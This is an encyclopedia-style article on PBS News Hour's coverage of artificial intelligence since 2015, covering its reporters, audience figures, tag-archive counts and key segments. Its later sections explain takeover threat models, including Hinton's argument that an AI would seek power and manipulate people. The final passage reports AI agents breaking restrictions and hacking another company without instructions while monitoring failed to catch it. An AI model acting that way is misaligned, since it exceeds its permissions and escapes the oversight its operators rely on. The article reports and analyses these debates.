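# PBS News Hour's coverage of artificial intelligence since 2015

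## The programme, its AI reporters and its audience

PBS News Hour is the weekday evening news programme of the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS), the network through which non-commercial television stations in the United States share programmes. Its coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2015 began more than seven years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of that coverage is studio interviews, in which an anchor or correspondent questions one or more guests. There are also filmed reports, for which a correspondent records several speakers on location and adds narration. The programme's website also publishes agency stories, which are text articles, mostly from the Associated Press (AP), that do not go on air.

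### Format and anchors

A weekday broadcast, such as PBS News' *August 26, 2026* (2026), runs for just under 58 minutes without commercial breaks. It credits sponsors at the beginning and end instead. Several longer segments, usually of five to ten minutes each, follow the lead story and a summary of the headlines. The evening newscasts of ABC, NBC and CBS fill a half-hour slot that includes advertisements, so a seven-minute item on AI would take up about a third of their news time, compared with an eighth of News Hour's.

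WETA, the public station in Washington, produces News Hour through a non-profit subsidiary. More than 350 stations broadcast the programme, according to the official history from PBS News. PBS does not own these stations, and each chooses its own time slot. Many repeat the programme late at night or early the next morning.

Gwen Ifill and Judy Woodruff became co-anchors in 2013. After Ifill died in November 2016, Woodruff anchored alone until December 2022. Amna Nawaz and Geoff Bennett took over in January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT appeared, so nearly all the coverage of the chatbot boom dates from their tenure. The programme's name changed from "NewsHour" to "News Hour" in 2024, when the website and social media accounts took the name PBS News.

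A half-hour weekend edition began in 2013 as PBS NewsHour Weekend, with Hari Sreenivasan anchoring from New York. In 2022 it moved to Washington under the name PBS News Weekend, and Bennett became its anchor. John Yang succeeded him at the end of that year and stayed until the final broadcast in January 2026.

### The people who report on AI

None of the programme's main AI reporters covers only AI. Each comes to the subject from another field, so their coverage differs.

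Bennett and Nawaz mostly conduct interviews. Bennett sometimes interviews a journalist who has already reported the story. In PBS News' *How worried should Americans be as AI threatens jobs?* (2026), he questioned Josh Tyrangiel about an article in The Atlantic. In PBS News' *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), he interviewed Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal rather than the researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI archive of PBS News includes a March 2026 interview in which Nawaz spoke with the digital forensics expert Hany Farid about telling real material from fake. At weekends, Yang also mostly conducted interviews, while Ali Rogin, the weekend correspondent, combined interviews with reporting on location.

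Paul Solman, Miles O'Brien and Stephanie Sy mostly film reports. Solman has been the programme's economics correspondent since 1985, but his interest in AI extends well beyond jobs. In PBS News' *Why we need a plan to prevent AI from defeating humanity*, he reported on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for spending money on working out how to manage machines that surpass people. Solman likes to use props and ask blunt questions. In an August 2024 report, he asked a robot connected to ChatGPT to rate the prospect of destruction from 1 to 10. It answered 3, which Solman restated as "something like a 30 percent chance" that AI will destroy humanity. The robot then denied that the number was a direct prediction. The exchange presents an abstract worry to a general audience in under a minute, but it is very weak evidence about the risk, because a chatbot's output is not a measurement and a rating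 on a ten-point scale is not a probability.

O'Brien covers science and aviation, and he too demonstrates AI on camera. In *AI Revolution*, a documentary for the separate PBS science series NOVA, he asks a chatbot called Pi to describe NOVA. Sy anchored News Hour's western edition from 2019 to 2025. She and her colleague Mary Fecteau filmed a profile of a man who treats a chatbot as his girlfriend.

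Sreenivasan and William Brangham do both kinds of work. Sreenivasan's nine-minute filmed report on the ethics of AI, *How smart is today's artificial intelligence?*, is dated 8 May 2015 and is among the oldest items in the tag archive, the PBS News website's list of everything its editors labelled "artificial intelligence". Brangham, a correspondent since 2012, reported in February 2026 on the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, and he now hosts a weekly programme on science and technology.

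### How many people watch

PBS stations make News Hour available to 98 percent of American households with a television. Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, is the usual source for how many people actually watch.

The Pew Research Center's *Public Broadcasting Fact Sheet* (Grieco, 2023) has the longest run of audience figures, based on numbers the programme supplied. A newer AP story, *PBS weekend newscasts shut down due to funding cuts* (Bauder, 2026), gives the weekend edition 827,000 viewers per show and the weekday programme roughly 1 million more, which implies about 1.8 million. *NBC Nightly News with Tom Llamas Is the Only Evening Newscast* (NBCUniversal News Group, 2025) gives the commercial networks' averages for late 2025.

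| Programme | Period | Average viewers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Hour | 2016 | 1,007,000 | Grieco |
| News Hour | 2017 | 1,187,000 | Grieco |
| News Hour | 2018 | 1,110,000 | Grieco |
| News Hour | 2019 | 1,018,000 | Grieco |
| News Hour | 2020 | 1,197,000 | Grieco |
| News Hour | 2021 (without mid-March to mid-August) | 989,000 | Grieco |
| News Hour | 2022 | 882,000 | Grieco |
| News Hour, weekdays | Published January 2026 | About 1.8 million (implied) | Bauder |
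| Weekend edition | Published January 2026 | 827,000 | Bauder |
| CBS Evening News | September–December 2025 | 4,010,000 | NBCUniversal News Group |
| NBC Nightly News | September–December 2025 | 6,187,000 | NBCUniversal News Group |
| ABC World News Tonight | September–December 2025 | 7,791,000 | NBCUniversal News Group |

The implied weekday audience for News Hour in 2026 is twice the average for 2022, and neither source explains the difference. The audience may have grown, or the method of counting may have changed. Grieco's figures cover people who watched live or later the same day, while Bauder does not state a rule, and including repeat broadcasts would raise the total. By late 2025 Nielsen was also combining its panel of households with larger sets of viewing data, the method used for the commercial networks' figures above. The figures therefore do not establish that News Hour doubled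 its audience after ChatGPT. Even the higher figure is less than half the audience of CBS, the smallest of its three commercial rivals.

An average audience is roughly the number of people watching in a typical minute. If two million people each watch half of a broadcast, the average is one million. A seven-minute segment on AI near the end may have had far more or far fewer viewers than the average for the whole programme. A yearly figure also averages quiet evenings with nights of major news. It can indicate the likely scale of a segment's television audience, but it does not measure how closely people watched or whether they changed their minds.

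Online figures are harder still to compare. The programme's website averaged more than 7.5 million unique visitors a month in 2020. For Election Day in November 2025, PBS News (2025) reported 2.8 million views on YouTube and more than 3 million on TikTok, where the organisation had 2.6 million followers. One TikTok clip about the New York mayoral race reached 2.4 million views, more than the implied weekday television audience. But the television figure counts viewers in an average minute, while one person can account for several online views, many of which end after a few seconds. The online figures were also for election news on an unusually busy day.

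There is no reliable audience count for any individual AI segment, including Bennett's interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A YouTube clip's view count covers only that platform and keeps rising for years after the broadcast. Adding it to a Nielsen average would count some people twice and miss others.

### The funding cuts and the start of Horizons

In July 2025 Congress eliminated $1.1 billion in federal funding for public broadcasting. President Trump had sought the cut and accused public broadcasters of bias against conservatives. *Onward! 50 years of PBS News Hour*, a fundraising newsletter by Barajas, said News Hour was without federal money for the first time since its founding.

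According to Grieco, individuals provided 27 percent of the programme's non-public funding in 2022, up from 3 percent in 2014, while foundations provided 51 percent and corporations the rest. The major corporate funders in 2026 were an accounting firm, a railway, a mobile phone company, a cruise line and an investment firm, none of which develops AI models. In October 2026 the organisation added a paid supporters' scheme, Press Pass, which PBS News' *Press releases* describes as a way to secure its finances.

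Despite this income, two editions closed. The western edition, which updated the broadcast for later time zones from a bureau in Arizona, closed in December 2025, and the weekend edition ended on 11 January 2026. In his farewell on PBS News (2026), Yang blamed the loss of federal funding and said the programme was ending "at least for the foreseeable future". Sara Just, the senior executive producer, told Bauder that "this is not a temporary decision". She did not consider the weekday programme to be at risk in the near future.

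Two half-hour discussion programmes, Compass Points on foreign affairs and Horizons on science, health and technology, took over the weekend slots. Staff record both during the week, which saves the cost of a weekend crew. When PBS News (2025) announced Horizons, it listed the "Artificial Intelligence race" as an example of the subjects the programme would cover. Brangham's first episode, on 17 January 2026, was about ultra-processed food. At least three of the first 19 episodes were about AI. One was about companionship. PBS News' *Can AI tools transform education for the better?* (2026) featured Salman Khan, founder of the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, and PBS News' *Why communities are revolting against data centers* (2026) featured the energy writer Michael Webber.

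The PBS News episode *Can AI companionship cure loneliness* (2026) featured the science writer Justin Gregg, The Atlantic's chief executive Nick Thompson, and Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brangham played part of Sy's report about the man with the chatbot girlfriend and asked them what they thought of it.

Turkle argued that a companion which is always available and never critical becomes the standard by which people judge one another. She said users start to accept pretended empathy as enough, and those who form such attachments early may never learn to cope with friction, illness and loss. Gregg considered attachment to objects normal, and almost always healthy when the object is a teddy bear or a musical instrument, but he saw a machine that uses language fluently without a human mind behind it as a different case.

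Thompson and Turkle disagreed about what to do. Thompson wanted firm lines between people and bots, and better design, including less flattery. Turkle objected that a better companion would deepen the attachment she feared, and said chatbots should stay mechanical. Brangham pointed out that no industry has willingly made its technology less effective. Thompson doubted anyone could slow development, given the money involved and the competition between American and Chinese companies.

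Brangham then made the case for chatbots, citing the shortage of therapists and former surgeon general Vivek Murthy's comparison of social isolation with smoking up to 15 cigarettes a day. Gregg replied that, on preliminary evidence, talking to a chatbot is probably better than nothing for a lonely person, though worse than talking to a human. Turkle objected to comparing chatbots with nothing. She said she had heard that comparison for 30 years and that it left out centres for old people and teenagers, meal deliveries and other help that people know how to give. Much of the dispute is about what chatbots should be compared with. Even a modest benefit counts in their favour if human help is truly unavailable, but it is a weak argument for them if a society could pay for that help and does not.

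Brangham had nearly 27 minutes, enough to follow an objection through several replies, which a seven-minute interview seldom allows. But nobody from a company that makes AI companions took part, and the one user appeared only in the clip.

### Other PBS programmes on AI

PBS carries several other programmes that cover AI, some with the same people. Sreenivasan's interview with Hinton on 9 May 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI*, was a segment of Amanpour and Company, not News Hour. PBS and the New York station WNET launched that late-night interview programme with the news channel CNN in September 2018, according to the programme notes to its *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). Bennett interviewed Hinton separately.

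Frontline is an investigative documentary series from the Boston public broadcaster GBH. It has its own YouTube channel, with more than 3.24 million subscribers according to GBH (2026), and its films often attract a million or more views. These figures cannot be used to estimate News Hour's audience.

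## How the amount and subjects of coverage changed after ChatGPT

PBS News tagged far more items "artificial intelligence" after ChatGPT's release than before. The tag archive gives only a rough estimate of the increase because it mixes broadcast segments with text articles and editors apply the tag unevenly.

### Counting the tag archive

On 11 June 2026, PBS News' list *artificial intelligence* had 34 pages of ten items, newest first. Items show a day and month but no year, so the years here are inferred from the events in each story. The first 29 pages and four items on page 30 date from January 2023 or later, which makes 294 items in just over 41 months, or about seven a month.

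The number for 2015 to 2022 is less certain. Page 30 has six items from those years, pages 31 and 32 have ten each, and the oldest page has three, for a total of 29. Judging by the page count, there could be another five to 14 from between May 2015 and July 2017. A total of 29 to 43 over eight years is one item every two or three months, so the rate since January 2023 is roughly 16 to 24 times higher. PBS News listed nothing between 2 June 2022 and 3 January 2023, a gap that includes ChatGPT's release and its first month.

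As a second check, the table below shows how long it took to fill a page. Each row covers ten consecutive items, and two items appear in both rows for 2024.

| Dates of the ten items | Time span | Broadcast | AP stories | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2017 – 19 December 2018 | 17 months | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 21 December 2018 – 24 February 2020 | 14 months | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 23 January – 4 April 2023 | 10 weeks | 4 | 5 | 1 |
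| 5 April – 15 May 2023 | 6 weeks | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 31 May – 13 July 2023 | 6 weeks | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 29 February – 27 March 2024 | 4 weeks | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 21 March – 20 May 2024 | 9 weeks | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 28 January – 8 May 2025 | 14 weeks | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 18 September – 28 October 2025 | 6 weeks | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The pace after ChatGPT was uneven, but even the slowest of the later pages filled about four times as fast as the pre-pandemic page that took 14 months. The pace has picked up recently. PBS News had 27 pages under the label on 1 December 2025 and 34 by June 2026, which implies about 11 new items a month.

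Most of the later items are news agency stories, so some of the increase may be due to how the website gets its text. AP supplied none of the ten items from 2017 and 2018 but half of the next ten, well before ChatGPT was released. In July 2023, PBS News carried an AP report that the agency had licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI. The list does not show whether the deal affected AP's reporting.

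Broadcast items are better evidence of what the programme's own staff chose to cover. There were six between July 2017 and December 2022, or one every 11 months, and 11 between January and mid-May 2023. The later pages in the table average about one broadcast item a month, which is well below the peak but still about 12 times the rate before 2023, so the increase was not just due to more agency copy.

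PBS News applies the label loosely. In 2025 it used the label for an article on why people say "um" and "wow" in conversation. Editors also use a second label, "AI", which only partly overlaps with the first. Of the 14 items under the main label from July 2017 to July 2019, four also appear under "AI", so adding the two lists together would count some items twice. The second list, PBS News' *AI*, ran to 23 pages in November 2026.

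An item count also gives a three-minute report the same weight as a 20-minute one. Because it covers only News Hour, it can't show whether the programme's AI coverage grew faster or slower than other news organisations'.

### Before ChatGPT: games, robots and forecasts

Several of the early stories were about contests between machines and people. In February 2015 PBS News ran a three-minute report from the British broadcaster ITN on software that taught itself to play old Atari video games. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the Google-owned company that built it, said the system received only the pixels on the screen, with no clues about the controls, scoring or strategy. After about two hours it played the paddle game Breakout as well as a skilled person. With more time, it learned to tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind it. It outplayed humans at more than half of the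 49 games tested. Hassabis thought AI powerful enough to worry about was "decades and decades away", but wanted people to start discussing the risks immediately.

Poker posed a different problem because players can't see each other's cards. *Carnegie Mellon wagers that an AI can take on the world's top poker players* (Scuiletti, 2015) previewed a match between a program called Claudico and four professionals, each of whom would play 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers gave one professional the same cards that the program held against another. Doug Polk, one of the four, hoped to "stand up for humanity", though he expected computers to win eventually.

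Two weeks later Woodruff told viewers that the professionals had won, and offered this as a sign that humans still had "quite an edge". But Carnegie Mellon University acknowledged that scientists did not consider the result statistically significant, so the humans' lead could have been due to chance. In January 2017 a later program, Libratus, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands by a statistically significant margin, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

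The programme's staff made the opposite mistake with the board game Go. In January 2016, Sreenivasan questioned O'Brien for eight minutes about Google's program AlphaGo, and the online summary of PBS News' *A.I. program conquers world's trickiest board game* (2016) describes AlphaGo as capable of beating "the top human players". Its main victory at that point was over the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, as Akpan (2016) reported the same day in *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game*. AlphaGo did not win a game against the world champion, Lee Sedol, until six weeks later, as Akpan reported on 9 March.

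*A short history of AI schooling humans at their own games* (Wagner, 2017) defended games as a simple way to measure AI. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which also makes them easy to explain on television. But a program that wins at Go may not be able to do anything else, so these victories gave viewers little idea of when AI would affect their own lives.

Sreenivasan addressed that larger question in the first report of his May 2015 series. He began with clips from science fiction films before turning to real fears. In an archive clip, the entrepreneur Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that "we are summoning the demon". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was more concerned about weapons that choose their own targets and decide when to fire. Sreenivasan illustrated the point with a BAE Systems drone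 and disclosed on air that the company had once sponsored NewsHour.

His other guests in the PBS News report disagreed about timing. Pieter Abbeel, also at Berkeley, considered superintelligence "still pretty far off". He was training a robot to take bars of soap off a shelf, but it had a broken arm on the day of filming and kept missing. Fei-Fei Li, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, thought machines with the full range of human abilities were very far away, and pointed out that a self-driving car could not tell a crumpled paper bag from a rock.

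The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to read and communicate at human levels by 2029 and to exceed human intelligence within 25 years, or by about 2040. He cited the Human Genome Project, which had completed only 1 percent of its work halfway through its 15 years but was doubling its output every year. Seven doublings take 1 percent past 100. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on the doubling continuing and on the end point being known. A genome has a known length, but there is no agreed scale for measuring a machine's progress towards human intelligence. Even so, his forecast about language looked much stronger by January 2023, when a guest on the same programme described a chatbot whose writing could pass for that of an average 18-year-old student.

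After the games, the subjects became more varied. In 2018 PBS News published articles about statisticians using AI to bet on the World Cup, a robot that assembled an IKEA chair, and software that located every solar panel in the United States. Coverage of harm also increased. A 2019 article listed by PBS News covered hiring systems that reinforced racial and gender inequality. Between 2020 and 2022 the site had stories about a company that collected billions of photographs for facial recognition and an algorithm that helped Oregon officials decide which families to investigate for child abuse. In most of these stories, a company or public agency used AI on people, often without their knowledge.

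### The first wave, January to March 2023

Bennett introduced a series, The A.I. Frontier, on 10 January 2023. In its opening report, Sy and Quran's *Advances in artificial intelligence raise new ethics concerns*, Sy asked ChatGPT for a haiku about a tabby cat and showed an image generator's picture of a tabby in a fedora, asleep on a beach. She also reported complaints from artists who had found their work in the data that companies used to train such programs.

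Her guest, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, was struck that AI had learned to write poetry and paint long before it could clean a toilet or put together a fast-food order. She worried most that companies were training these systems to please their users. She thought this aim was far too limited for something so persuasive, and asked who would decide what the systems told everyone.

Four days later the weekend edition covered students' use of ChatGPT to cheat, shortly after New York City's public schools had blocked it. In Yang and Zahn's *Educators worry about students using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Darren Hick, who taught philosophy at Furman University in South Carolina, described catching a student who had used ChatGPT for an essay on David Hume. He said its sentences were well written but parts of it were thoroughly wrong, whereas plagiarised essays are usually patched together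 in a panic. In an analysis that PBS News published in February, Jonathan May explained that ChatGPT can write well and still be wrong because its purpose is to produce plausible sentences, not true ones.

Hick argued that students weigh the effort of cheating against the risk, and that ChatGPT had sharply reduced the effort. He therefore raised the risk by warning that he would discard any suspicious essay and give the student an oral examination on the spot. He liked another teacher's idea of having students criticise an essay by ChatGPT, but wondered what would stop them from getting ChatGPT to write the criticism too. Hick had confirmed his suspicion with a detection program. Yang did not ask how often the program was wrong, though an error would matter a great deal to a student who had written the essay honestly.

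On 4 February the security expert Bruce Schneier told Brangham that such detectors were in an arms race they would lose. The interview, Brangham and Hartman's *Security expert warns of AI tools' potential threat to democracy*, was about lobbying. American agencies must invite public comments on draft rules, and a program could submit millions of comments, each worded differently. Fake comments had already flooded the Federal Communications Commission, but they were crude enough to recognise. Schneier predicted that officials would either ignore comments not made in person or make people prove that they were human.

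Brangham asked whether the same tools might help citizens put their views to legislators. Schneier agreed and welcomed the idea. He objected to using AI to invent a million people and their opinions, but not to a million real people using it to express themselves better. The two kinds of comment could look identical, so officials can apply his distinction only if they can verify who sent them. Schneier had no example of anyone using ChatGPT in this way, so the segment is best understood as a forecast.

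Desjardins and Corkery's *Concerns rise over treatment of human workers behind AI technology* looked at the people who label data for AI companies. Sonam Jindal of the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI explained that a program learns to tell cats from dogs using thousands of pictures that people have labelled. Many of these workers live in poorer countries and find the work through online platforms. Some earn pennies for a task, have to look at disturbing material, and can do little if they are refused payment. Jindal wanted legal protection for them and, until then, voluntary guidelines for developers. She gave no figures for wages or the size of the workforce, and no worker took part in the segment.

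The arts correspondent Jeffrey Brown reported a sharper disagreement in PBS News' filmed report *Artificial intelligence raises questions about future of art* (2023). Refik Anadol, who had made a constantly changing abstract work from about 35 million images of coral, saw AI as a brush and himself as the artist. Dhyandra Lawson, a curator in Los Angeles, recalled that critics had once dismissed photography because a machine did the work. The illustrator Molly Crabapple said that companies had trained their image generators on artists' work without permission, and that publishers that had hired illustrators a year earlier were now using AI for book covers. She expected people who draw for a living to lose their incomes, though she did not expect human creativity to disappear.

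Anadol's example does not address Crabapple's objection to cheap public products trained on other people's pictures, because he and his team build their own programs and choose their own data. The comparison with photography is also incomplete, since a camera does not need existing paintings to work.

These segments differ from the earlier coverage mainly because AI had become a product that viewers could use themselves. In 2015 Woodruff said that AI was already all around them, but her examples were cash machines and navigation systems, in which it was hidden. In 2023 anyone could repeat Sy's experiment at home. Most guests in 2015 were researchers and inventors who built intelligent machines, while those in 2023 were a reporter, a philosophy teacher, a security expert, a labour advocate and people from the art world. None of the 2023 guests spoke for a company that sold the new products.

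### From new products to politics and business

Politics soon became a main subject. Within two weeks in May 2023, PBS News listed items on a Senate hearing with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, a White House briefing on the risks of AI, and the European Union's plans to regulate it. Six of the ten items listed for March 2024 were about actions or warnings by governments and international bodies. Six of the ten listed for September and October 2025 were about companies, including Amazon's decision to cut 14,000 corporate jobs and Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel.

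AP wrote all 12 of those stories. The four broadcast items in the same two lists were about AI companions, misleading videos, wildfire fighting and, in PBS News' October 2025 list, relationships with chatbots. Someone who only watched the programme would therefore have seen much less about regulation and corporate deals than someone who read the website.

The program has since covered the AI business too. The items that PBS News listed under the "AI" label in November 2026 include Brangham's interview with the editor Jessica Lessin. They discussed Anthropic's public share offering, the largest ever, and whether a company worth a trillion dollars would keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

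## Warnings that people could lose control of AI

Anthropic's promise to develop AI responsibly matters most to people who think the technology could escape human control. News Hour has covered that fear since at least 2015, when Sreenivasan played Musk's remark comparing AI development to summoning a demon. In 2017, Solman devoted a full report to the subject.

### Bostrom's case for early spending

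Solman's report on the philosopher Nick Bostrom aired on 20 July 2017. Woodruff introduced superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly every mental task, as "a long, long way from the stuff of sci-fi movies". She added that several prominent people were still worried about it.

Solman began with scenes from science fiction films, including one in which a machine asks whether someone might switch it off. He followed them with the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and with Musk, who had warned American state governors the same week as Solman's report. The films gave viewers something to picture, but their machines are characters with fears of their own, and Bostrom's argument does not depend on machines having feelings.

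Solman, who covers economics, said on air that the economics angle was Bostrom's attempt to work out how best to invest in humanity's future. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Charities that fight disease are one option, but Bostrom was more interested in existential risks, those that could wipe out the species. He set global warming aside because plenty of others were already worrying about it, and named machine superintelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as the greatest risks. People cannot "uninvent" any of these once someone has published the knowledge.

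Bostrom thought machines could surpass people because he saw no reason to believe that human intelligence was anywhere near the maximum. The human brain is the source of nearly all technology and complex social organisation, and is why people live so differently from chimpanzees. Yet he suspected that humans were the "stupidest possible species" capable of building a technological civilisation. He therefore wanted money spent on keeping very intelligent machines under control and in line with human intentions. One approach was to use an AI's own intelligence to learn what people value.

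This argument does not depend on superintelligence being close. If nobody can reverse the invention, work on controlling it has to come first, and money should do more good in a field that few others are funding. The argument does assume that early research will be useful for machines that nobody has built yet. Bostrom did not give a probability or a sum of money. Solman mentioned the objection that programs that win at chess or Go are only software for particular tasks, but he did not interview anyone who held that view. He ended by suggesting that investing in control now might do the most good for present and future people.

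### Hinton's argument about subgoals

In April 2023, Bennett discussed the growing number of warnings with Seth Dorbin of the Responsible AI Institute in *Potential dangers as AI grows more sophisticated and popular*. On 5 May, he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, in *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society*, which runs for almost eight and a half minutes.

In the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, Bennett asks Hinton what he can now say that he couldn't at Google. Hinton replies that Google did not silence him, but that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves. He lists fake news, political polarisation, unemployment and discrimination as risks, then says he wants to talk about another risk, that superintelligent AI could take control from people.

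Hinton began by comparing brains with digital systems. A brain uses about 30 watts and learns by changing the strength of around 100 trillion connections between its neurons. A digital system uses something like a megawatt during training and has only about a trillion connections, a hundredth as many, yet it can learn much more than any one person knows. Hinton took this as a sign that the digital system has a better learning algorithm than the brain.

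The comparison supports the narrower point that these systems fit a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections. Hinton also said that such a system had read "every novel that ever was", so some of its advantage may come from how much it has read rather than from a better way of learning.

Bennett then asked why an AI would want to manipulate people, and whether that would require sentience. Hinton put sentience aside and gave an argument that works in four steps:

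1. People give a system a goal and the ability to create subgoals. Someone who wants to get to the airport, for example, has the subgoal of finding a taxi.
2. The system notices that one subgoal, getting more control, makes it easier to achieve all the others.
3. It therefore seeks power, even though the goal that people gave it was perfectly reasonable.
4. Because it is much smarter than people, it manipulates them into giving it more power, and they may have no idea that this is happening.

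For the last step, Hinton gave the example of a parent who asks a two-year-old to choose between peas and cauliflower. The child doesn't realise it could refuse both. He also pointed out that a person can invade a building in Washington without going there, by manipulating others. A system that had read Machiavelli and everything else might be far better at manipulation than any politician.

A machine could be dangerous without being conscious, hostile, or given bad instructions. Power is useful for almost any purpose, so a system that plans well has a reason to seek it. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Bostrom had written about it years earlier, but Solman's report did not mention it, which left viewers without an explanation of how people might lose control of AI.

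It also assumes that the system has goals broad enough, and plans far enough ahead, for power to be worth the effort. A traveller who needs to get to the airport, for example, does better to call a taxi than to take over the taxi company. The system's designers must have failed to make it respect limits, and must also fail to notice and stop it. The system must also be better than people at strategy and persuasion. Hinton expected machines more intelligent than people "quite soon", but he gave no date and no probability that they would take over.

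Bennett raised other experts' objection that talk of a dystopian future distracts from misinformation, fraud and discrimination. Hinton agreed that those problems were important and that people should work on them too. He said he only wanted to add the threat of a machine takeover, partly because he thought countries could cooperate on it. He argued that a takeover would be as bad for the Chinese as for Americans and Europeans, and that rival governments had worked together to make nuclear war less likely.

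That reply shows that Hinton doesn't dismiss present harms, but the critics were also pointing out that attention is limited, and eight minutes on takeover is time not spent on fraud. The comparison with nuclear war also has a weakness, because no country expects to gain from a nuclear war, whereas a government may expect large gains from powerful AI until it loses control.

Hinton did not want development to stop. He expected AI to help predict floods and improve solar panels, and described an AI family doctor with experience of a few hundred million patients, including many with the same rare disease. He proposed putting "more or less equal resources" into making AI more powerful and into keeping it under control. The money for control would also go toward reducing bad side effects, so it could fund some work on the present harms that concerned his critics. He and Bennett did not discuss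 who should provide the money.

Bennett asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it. Hinton said it was both, because defence departments develop much of this technology and would not necessarily make kindness to people its first rule. This danger is separate from the one in his main argument, because an AI that obeys perfectly can still do great harm on behalf of whoever controls it.

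News Hour showed a clip from this interview in August 2024, but it is unclear whether the programme has interviewed Hinton again. It later added a note to the online transcript about his 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, which he shared with John Hopfield.

### The debate of August 2024

In his second report on the subject, Solman questioned a robot about the end of the world. PBS News Hour's *Experts debate level of threat AI advances pose to humanity* (2024) presents the worried side mainly through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Its sceptics are Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert at Stanford, and Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn.

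Yudkowsky predicted that if companies keep making AI smarter, it will kill everyone, and his "wild" guess was that this would happen within his and Solman's lifetimes. He argued that a system smarter than humanity would want to become independent of it, for instance by no longer relying on electricity that people generate, and that humanity would become "collateral damage" as the system expanded. His best argument was that the leaders of the top three companies would prefer not to wipe out humanity but would believe the choice was not theirs, because they had to stay ahead of their competitors.

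Kaplan replied that "there's no they there". Machines do not want or need anything, he said, and people build them to their own specifications. He was much more afraid of what humans might do with AI. This is a good answer to the Terminator films, which Solman had just shown, but a weaker answer to Hinton. A program can choose steps that bring it closer to a goal without wanting anything in the human sense, and Hinton's worry began with a specification that looked reasonable. Solman interviewed the two sides separately, so Kaplan never had to address this point.

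Hoffman rated the threat at two out of ten, while an AI avatar of him rated it three or four. He compared humanity's risks, which already include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and climate change, to an investor's portfolio. He argued that AI adds a risk but could lower the total by reducing several of the others, and he thought it was the only way to prevent a future pandemic.

This was the sceptics' strongest argument because it can hold even if AI poses some danger. But it depends on the sizes of the risks, which Hoffman did not estimate. It also treats AI as a single thing, when the systems that help to design vaccines may not be the ones that could escape control. Solman did not mention that Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI.

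Solman answered that he would leave a room if there were a one in ten chance of a time bomb in it. He would lose almost nothing by leaving a room, but giving up AI would mean losing the benefits Hoffman had described. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who appeared briefly, compared AI to a hammer, which people can use to do great things or to kill, and said he expected AI to be "tremendously net good". Nobody in the report discussed what a government should do.

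### Regulation under Biden and Trump

Other segments dealt with that question. After Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, Brangham interviewed Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had appeared at the same hearing. The summary of *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed* mentions comparisons of AI to the industrial revolution and the atomic bomb. A month later, in *Biden meets with tech leaders to discuss future of AI*, Bennett asked the law professor Ryan Calo about the federal government's role.

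In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees published a letter calling for more openness and better protection for whistleblowers. In PBS News Hour's *Current, former employees call for OpenAI transparency*, Bennett spoke to National Public Radio journalist Bobby Allyn about their warning.

The programme also interviewed journalists about the main policy changes under President Trump. In July 2025 Nawaz interviewed Will Oremus for PBS News Hour's *What's in Trump's new AI policy and why it matters* (2025). Trump had signed three orders, which targeted "ideological bias" in chatbots, made it easier to build data centres and encouraged exports of American AI. Bennett spoke to the technology journalist Jacob Ward in November about a draft order to override state AI rules, and again in December after Trump signed one. PBS News Hour's *Trump's executive order limits state regulations of AI*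 describes the signed order as a big win for technology companies, but one that would probably be challenged in court.

A journalist can explain several positions in a few minutes, but an interviewer can press an official or executive to defend one. Journalists also are not always neutral. In the November interview on PBS, Ward said that company leaders had a "faith-based idea" of a utopia after the disruption.

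In June 2026 the administration, which had tried to limit state regulation of AI, forced Anthropic to disable its newest and most powerful models. Anthropic said the administration cited national security concerns without specifying them. Nawaz called the move unprecedented on PBS News Hour, and Sy discussed it with the reporter Amrith Ramkumar.

### August to November 2026

Between 31 August and 29 September 2026 the programme broadcast at least six interviews about AI safety.

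| Date | Interviewer | Guest | Guest's occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Brangham | Gary Marcus | AI researcher |
| 9 September | Bennett | Amrith Ramkumar | Newspaper reporter |
| 14 September | Nawaz | Stephen Witt | Journalist and author |
| 15 September | Bennett | Mark Warner | Democratic senator |
| 17 September | Bennett | Jacob Coxon | Former AI company researcher |
| 29 September | Bennett | Gary Marcus | AI researcher |

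PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) gave Marcus six and a half minutes to explain what had gone wrong with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents had broken restrictions at several companies, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked into another AI company without instructions to do so.

He agreed that the systems were becoming more powerful, but he blamed OpenAI's weak supervision more than the agents' abilities. One system had written that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", and he thought monitoring should have caught this. He told Brangham and Norris that the agents were "not actually that smart". Telling them not to harm people or steal passwords does not work reliably, because they do not really understand the instruction.

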